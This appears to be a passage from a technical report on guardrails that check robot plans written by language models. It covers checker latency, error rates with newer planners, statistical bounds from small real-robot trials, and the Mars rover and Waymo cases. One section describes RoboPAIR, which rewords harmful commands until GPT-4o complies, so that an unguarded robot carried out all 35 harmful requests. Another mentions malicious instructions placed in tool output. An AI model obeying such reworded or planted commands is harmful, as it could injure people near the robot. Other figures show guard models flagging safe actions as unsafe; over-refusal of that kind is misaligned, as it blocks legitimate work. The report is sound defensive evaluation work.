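The trained classifiers took between 0.12 and 0.60 seconds. AgentSpec only compares strings and states, so its time rounds to zero. The other three guardrails in the table call language models. A system could check hundreds of retried plans against AgentSpec's rules in the time RoboGuard takes for one check, although the time spent on planner calls would still add up.

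The ratios for whole episodes are harder to interpret, because an episode ends early when a guardrail stops it. If a normal episode lasts 10 seconds, a guardrail that rejected every command after 0.2 seconds would have a ratio of 0.02 and appear to save time. For the attacked episodes that Llama Guard's command check stopped, the ratios were between 0.02 and 0.06.

Stopping episodes early lowers the average time ratio, and this affects RoboSafe's ratio more than the others because it interrupted 91% of the safe tasks with GPT-4o. Suppose a guardrail makes completed episodes take six times as long as normal, but stops nine in ten episodes at twice the normal time. The average ratio is then 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.4, well below the ratio of 6 for completed tasks. RoboSafe's ratio of 4.45 probably understates the delay for completed tasks in the same way.

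The ratio also depends on how long an episode takes without the guardrail. Adding 7.59 seconds nearly triples the length of a 4.3-second episode and makes a half-second episode about 16 times as long. The benchmark doesn't explain why the ratios are much larger with DeepSeek-V3.2, but shorter episodes may be part of the reason. If a real robot took three minutes to clear a table, even RoboSafe's 22.81 seconds would add only about 13%. The added seconds are therefore more useful to a designer than the ratios.

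*RoboSafe* reports a much shorter time for its own system, 0.15 seconds compared with 0.13 seconds for the same agent without a guardrail. It defines this as the time to verify and carry out the action. GPT-4o could hardly plan an action from a camera image in 0.13 seconds, so the figures almost certainly leave out the calls to language models. In the same comparison, ThinkSafe also takes 0.15 seconds, even though it queries a model about every action, and AgentSpec takes 0.23. RoboSafe's 0.15 seconds is probably the time taken to run conditions that the model has already written. The October benchmark measured the time RoboSafe takes to write and run them over a whole episode.

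In its own tests, RoboGuard used one model call and about 4,330 tokens (the pieces of text a language model processes) per check. If it started from scratch each time, three attempts would use about 13,000 tokens. But RoboGuard's formulas don't depend on the plan, so the software could keep them as long as the map stays the same and run only the automaton on the next plan. RoboSafe's conditions depend on the proposed action, so a new action needs new conditions.

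Fast rules can also decide when a slow check is necessary. In the experiments by Xiao and colleagues, a rule-based filter ruled out checks that obviously didn't apply at a given moment. Without the filter, the guard agent ran between 25.2 and 37.0 times per task, depending on the kind of risk. With it, the range was 10.0 to 15.7, and the guard agent still prevented the harm in every case. Xiao and colleagues don't give times in seconds, because these depend on the speed of remote servers. If each run took two seconds, the filter would save about half a minute per task.

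The tests also compared stopping with recovery. When the system blocked a danger and did not try to recover, it needed only 1.0 to 8.8 guard calls per task, but it safely finished the harmless part of the task in none of the runs for four kinds of risk, and in 14.8% and 8.9% of runs for the other two. With recovery, it did so in at least 97.8% of runs. Much of that recovery was correction rather than regeneration, for example removing a malicious instruction from a tool's output before the agent read it.

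### What the robot does while it waits

A robot driving at 0.5 metres per second covers 3.8 metres in the 7.59 seconds that RoboGuard takes to check a plan. If each new plan takes another 5 seconds to write, three attempts last about 38 seconds, during which the robot would travel 19 metres. This delay matters when the robot is already carrying out a plan and a change in the scene, such as a person stepping into the corridor, requires a new one. It hardly matters before the robot starts moving.

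The robot therefore needs a holding action, something safe to do until the checker accepts a plan. A wheeled robot in an empty corridor can stop. A robot in a fire exit should first leave the doorway, one that is pouring should tilt the bottle back, and one that has just turned on a stove should turn it off. Somebody has to check the holding action in advance, because the robot will need it when no new plan has passed.

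*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha et al., 2024) describes a controller designed to allow for this delay in vehicles such as drones. A fast detector checks the robot's observations for anything unusual. When it finds something, a slower language model decides which fallback plan to use, such as landing somewhere else. In the meantime, the controller keeps the drone moving, but only along paths from which every fallback plan remains possible.

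A controller that runs a holding action while the model regenerates its output needs a limit on the wait. Capping the number of attempts provides one only if each call to the model also has a time limit. It makes more sense to cap the total time, based on how long the holding action stays safe, and allow as many attempts as fit.

The scene may also change during the wait. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, a person covers more than 10 metres while RoboGuard checks one plan. By the time the plan is accepted, a corridor it relies on may no longer be empty, so a fast check has to run again just before the robot moves.

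When time remains, the reason for the rejection is a better guide to the next step than the number of attempts. If the plan includes an object that doesn't exist, it is worth asking the model again with a list of the real objects in the prompt. If only a speed is too high, the checker can lower it without involving the model. If the same rule rejects two quite different plans because of the same fact, such as what a bowl is made of, that fact may be wrong, and the system should send the robot to look at the bowl or ask the robot's owner. An owner may take minutes to answer, though, and a robot holding a hot pan near a child may have only two or three seconds, which is less than RoboGuard needs for its first check.

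## Whether the measured error rates hold for newer models and working robots

Most published error rates for these checkers come from simulated homes in which an older model, such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote the plans. Stronger models now exist. A better planner should improve some of the results, but others depend on the rules, the world model and the building, which don't change with the planner.

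### What a better planner changes

Take a checker that wrongly rejects 5% of correct plans and misses 30% of wrong ones, and pair it with better and better planners. If all tasks are equally hard and the robot has one attempt at each, the results are:

| Share of plans that are correct | Wrong plans executed | Plans rejected | Rejections that are mistaken | Average attempts if retries were unlimited |
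|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.0% | 18.0% | 22% | 1.22 |
| 95% | 1.5% | 8.3% | 58% | 1.09 |
| 99% | 0.3% | 5.7% | 88% | 1.06 |

With the best planner, the robot is 20 times less likely to execute a wrong plan, and retries become rarer. But the checker still rejects 5% of correct plans, so about seven in eight of its rejections are mistakes. A designer who replaces the planner should therefore also review the rules.

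The table keeps the miss rate at 30%, which is probably too low for newer planners. Suppose an old planner writes 100 bad plans, of which the rules cover 80. A new planner avoids nine tenths of the covered errors, such as naming objects that aren't there, but only half of the others. It writes 18 bad plans, and the rules cover 8 of them. The robot is safer, since uncovered errors have fallen from 20 to 10, but coverage has dropped from 80% to 44%. These numbers are invented, and a new planner could just as well make mistakes that the rules catch more easily. Either way, coverage measured on GPT-4o's plans depends on the errors GPT-4o makes as well as on the rules.

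Missing or wrong facts are harder for a planner to compensate for. If the planner and the checker use the same record, and it omits the spoon in the soup, even a very capable planner has no information about the spoon, though its plan might include looking in the bowl first if the robot's software allows that. A better planner also can't stop the checker from rejecting good plans because of a wrong entry in the record.

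### Tests on newer models

No study seems to have measured how often a rule-based checker errs when a 2026 frontier model writes the plans. Two studies come close. Zhu and colleagues tested planners as recent as GPT-6 Astra and still found harm rates of at least 9%, but their guardrail uses learned scores. Sobczak and colleagues used fixed thresholds with GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, to judge commands rather than plans.

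In October 2026, *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested planning by nine models from 2025 or earlier. The benchmark has 243 household tasks, and a typical scene contains 96 objects and 12 potential hazards. Some hazards arise during the task, such as a metal spoon in the microwave, and others remain afterwards, such as a stove left on. Every task had at least one safe solution, and the models received a complete written description of each scene, so poor perception can't explain their failures. Gemini 3 Pro did best, completing 190 of the 243 tasks safely (78.19%). The other models stayed below 65%.

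So removing the problem of missing facts doesn't remove the need for a checker, at least with those models. The benchmark even contains one. Its simulator tests each action against 41 hazard causes, written as conditions on the properties of objects. Nobody needs new software to find out how many of Gemini's 53 failures a rule-based checker could have prevented, since the simulator could reject the hazardous action and ask for another. (Some of the 53 may be unfinished tasks rather than unsafe ones.)

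Farag and colleagues also asked the models to judge 500 safe and 500 unsafe actions, one at a time. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | Unsafe actions recognised | Safe actions called unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 10.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4% | 21.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8% | 6.6% |

GPT-5-mini, which is newer than GPT-4.1, missed far fewer dangers but flagged more harmless actions. A designer who upgrades the model inside a guardrail such as RoboGuard or RoboSafe could likewise see fewer misses but more false positives. The best planner of the nine had the highest false-positive rate of these five, while Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, had the lowest. The prompt's general reminder about safety may have made all of them more cautious.

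Recognising danger in pictures appears to be harder. On a test in *EMBGuard* (2026), people scored 85.6 for recognising whether there was a potential risk, and GPT-5.1 scored 55.5. People also had difficulty identifying the actual hazard, scoring 63.6 to GPT-5.1's 31.9.

Newer models are not always safer. *RAIL Guard* (2026), a study of software agents rather than robots, found that GPT-5.3 made unsafe tool calls in 16.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% for GPT-5.2, although its text was unsafe less often. According to the paper, training for agentic coding probably made GPT-5.3 more willing to call tools of any kind. The best place for the check also varied by model. Checking only the text worked best for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but did little for GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, which needed a check before each action.

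One way to measure this dependence is to test a checker on plans from a planner that wasn't used to develop it. In *PlanGuard*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a plan checker on the output of five planners and included 500 plans from a sixth in its tests. The 2-billion-parameter version averaged 87.15% accuracy over four test sets, which covered new scenes and new kinds of hazard as well as the new planner. Written rules have no training data, but the people who wrote them may have tuned them to one planner's output, such as the names it uses for objects.

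### Trials on real robots

RoboGuard has had the best-documented physical trial of these guardrails. Ravichandran and colleagues tested it on a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot with a depth camera and a laser scanner, which built its map as it drove. GPT-4o planned the robot's actions. The team tested seven harmful behaviours, such as blocking an emergency exit, each worded five ways, along with ten safe tasks.

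When the team simply asked for the harmful behaviours, GPT-4o refused all 35 on its own. They then used RoboPAIR, an automated method of rewording commands until a model complies. Without RoboGuard, the robot then complied with all 35. RoboGuard stopped all of them and let all ten safe tasks through. This is slightly better than its results in simulation, which the team attributes to the harder situations they could construct there. The physical trial shows that the system runs on a real robot with a map from real sensors, but it was the easier of the two tests.

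Ten safe tasks are also very few. If a checker wrongly rejects a share f of safe tasks, it accepts n of them in a row with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest f for which that probability is still 5% is

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten tasks, this one-sided 95% bound is 25.9%, so RoboGuard's perfect score on safe tasks is compatible with wrongly rejecting about one safe task in four. That rate is plausible, because RoboGuard stopped 25.3% of the safe commands in the SafeGate benchmark. A checker with that false-positive rate would accept all ten safe tasks about 5% of the time, while one with the 3.34% rate that RoboGuard showed in the October benchmark would do so about 71% of the time. The trial makes the lower rate more likely but can't rule out the higher one.

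The same formula applies to misses:

| Result | Highest true error rate it allows |
|---|---|
| 10 of 10 safe tasks accepted | 25.9% false positives |
| 35 of 35 harmful commands stopped | 8.2% misses |
| 7 of 7 harmful behaviours stopped, counting each once | 34.8% misses |
| 2 of 2 harmful tasks stopped | 77.6% misses |

The table includes the third row because five wordings of one request aren't five independent tests. If RoboGuard's model writes a good formula about the exit, RoboGuard will probably stop all five. A fair bound lies somewhere between 8.2% and 34.8%. Both figures assume that the tasks were a random sample of what the robot would meet in use, but the researchers chose them. To bring the bound on false positives down to 5%, the Jackal would have needed to complete 59 different safe tasks without a wrongful rejection.

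The last row describes the trial in *RoboSafe*. GPT-4o controlled a myCobot 280-Pi, a small six-jointed arm with a suction pump and a camera. One task was to swing a knife about, and the other was to drop a wooden cube on a person lying below. RoboSafe stopped the arm in both tasks, after the arm had already picked up the knife or the cube. The trial included no safe tasks, so it couldn't measure false positives, the result most in doubt after RoboSafe interrupted 91% of safe tasks in the October benchmark. The paper doesn't report how often the team repeated either task.

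Obi and colleagues ran SafeGate on a real robot to test its later stages, from turning hazard templates into conditions to monitoring those conditions during motion. They report that the templates stopped unsafe commands, that the system requested a new template when it met a hazard without one, and that the monitor was useful. They give no counts, so their results don't provide an error rate. Once the monitor halts, it also rejects every later action. That is sensible after a real violation, but after a false positive somebody presumably has to restart the robot. A trial in a real home would need to count those restarts.

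None of these trials measured retries or waiting time.

### A Mars rover and a robotaxi

Some organisations already check a foundation model's output before a real machine moves. On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres on Mars along routes planned by Anthropic's Claude models. According to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the models worked from orbital images and slope data. Engineers then ran the drive commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and verified over 500,000 telemetry variables before sending the commands.

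Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that this simulation predicted the rover's positions and looked for hazards along the route. Engineers also reviewed the plans and made changes that the company, which has an interest in the matter, calls minor. At one narrow corridor, ground photographs that Claude had never received showed sand ripples more clearly than the orbital images did, so the rover's drivers divided the route more finely. As with the spoon in the soup, the model lacked a fact, and people with better data supplied it.

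In the one change described, people corrected the plan instead of rejecting it. Neither organisation explains what would have happened if the simulation had found a serious fault. Neither gives a rejection rate, though a rate based on two drives would mean little. Unlike a household robot, the rover can stay parked while engineers on Earth check its next route, so a rejected plan takes up working time but doesn't put anyone at risk from a moving machine.

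Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a generative model that proposes trajectories for its driverless taxis and a separate onboard layer that verifies them. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if one breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo doesn't specify whether the car then brakes, follows another trajectory or has the model generate a new one, and its descriptions of the layer include no rejection rate.

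Waymo's validation layer is only partly rule-based. The limits and laws are rules, but Waymo calls the system "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning. Waymo also calls the layer independent, although in its 2025 account the main foundation model produces signals for trajectory validation. If the layer relies on those signals to locate pedestrians, the model and the layer could both miss the same person. Waymo may well have other safeguards against that.

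Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that even the best models still hallucinate and that a machine in the physical world cannot "hit refresh" (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). This is a fair objection to relying on regeneration in traffic, but it wouldn't apply to the rover.

Waymo does publish crash data. Over more than 220 million driverless miles up to March 2026, Waymo (2026) reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same areas. That is far more operating experience than any household robot has, but the crash figures measure the whole system. They don't show whether the checking layer intervenes every mile or almost never.

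### What a field study would have to count

A useful study would report misses, false positives, retries and waiting time, each per hour in which the robot is working. Suppose a household robot makes 20 plans an hour, 99% of them correct, with the checker from the first table. Assume RoboGuard's 7.59 seconds for each check and 5 seconds to write a new plan, and count one retry after each rejection:

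| Per hour of operation | How to find it | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | people review accepted plans | 0.06 |
| False positives | people review rejected plans | 0.99 |
| Retries | software log | 1.13 |
| Waiting time | software log | about 166 seconds |

Retries account for only about 14 of the 166 seconds of delay. The rest comes from the first check on each plan, which nearly all plans pass, so a study that timed only the rejections would leave out most of the delay.

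Misses take the most work to find because the robot executes a missed plan like any other, and often nothing visible goes wrong. In this example, about one in 315 accepted plans is a miss, or about one every 17 hours. To find ten, reviewers would have to check about 3,150 plans from 167 hours of work, whereas they could find ten false positives in the rejections from a single long day. They could save effort by focusing on plans that involve heat, blades or chemicals, as long as they also sample the rest. If they checked every plan from 100 hours and found no misses, the true rate could still be about one every 33 hours.

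False positives would be easier to study if the checker first ran without blocking any plans. It would log the plans it would have rejected while a person with a stop button supervised the robot. A logged plan that the robot completed without harm may be a false positive, but someone would still have to review it, because one harmless run doesn't prove a plan was safe. Measuring retries and waiting time would require a second period in which the checker can reject plans.

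The log should also record the planner's version and the state of the world model at each decision. Suppliers update their models often, and an average across an update would mix the error rates of two different planners. Engineers could also use the saved states to give the new planner the same tasks and check its plans against the existing rules before it controls the robot.
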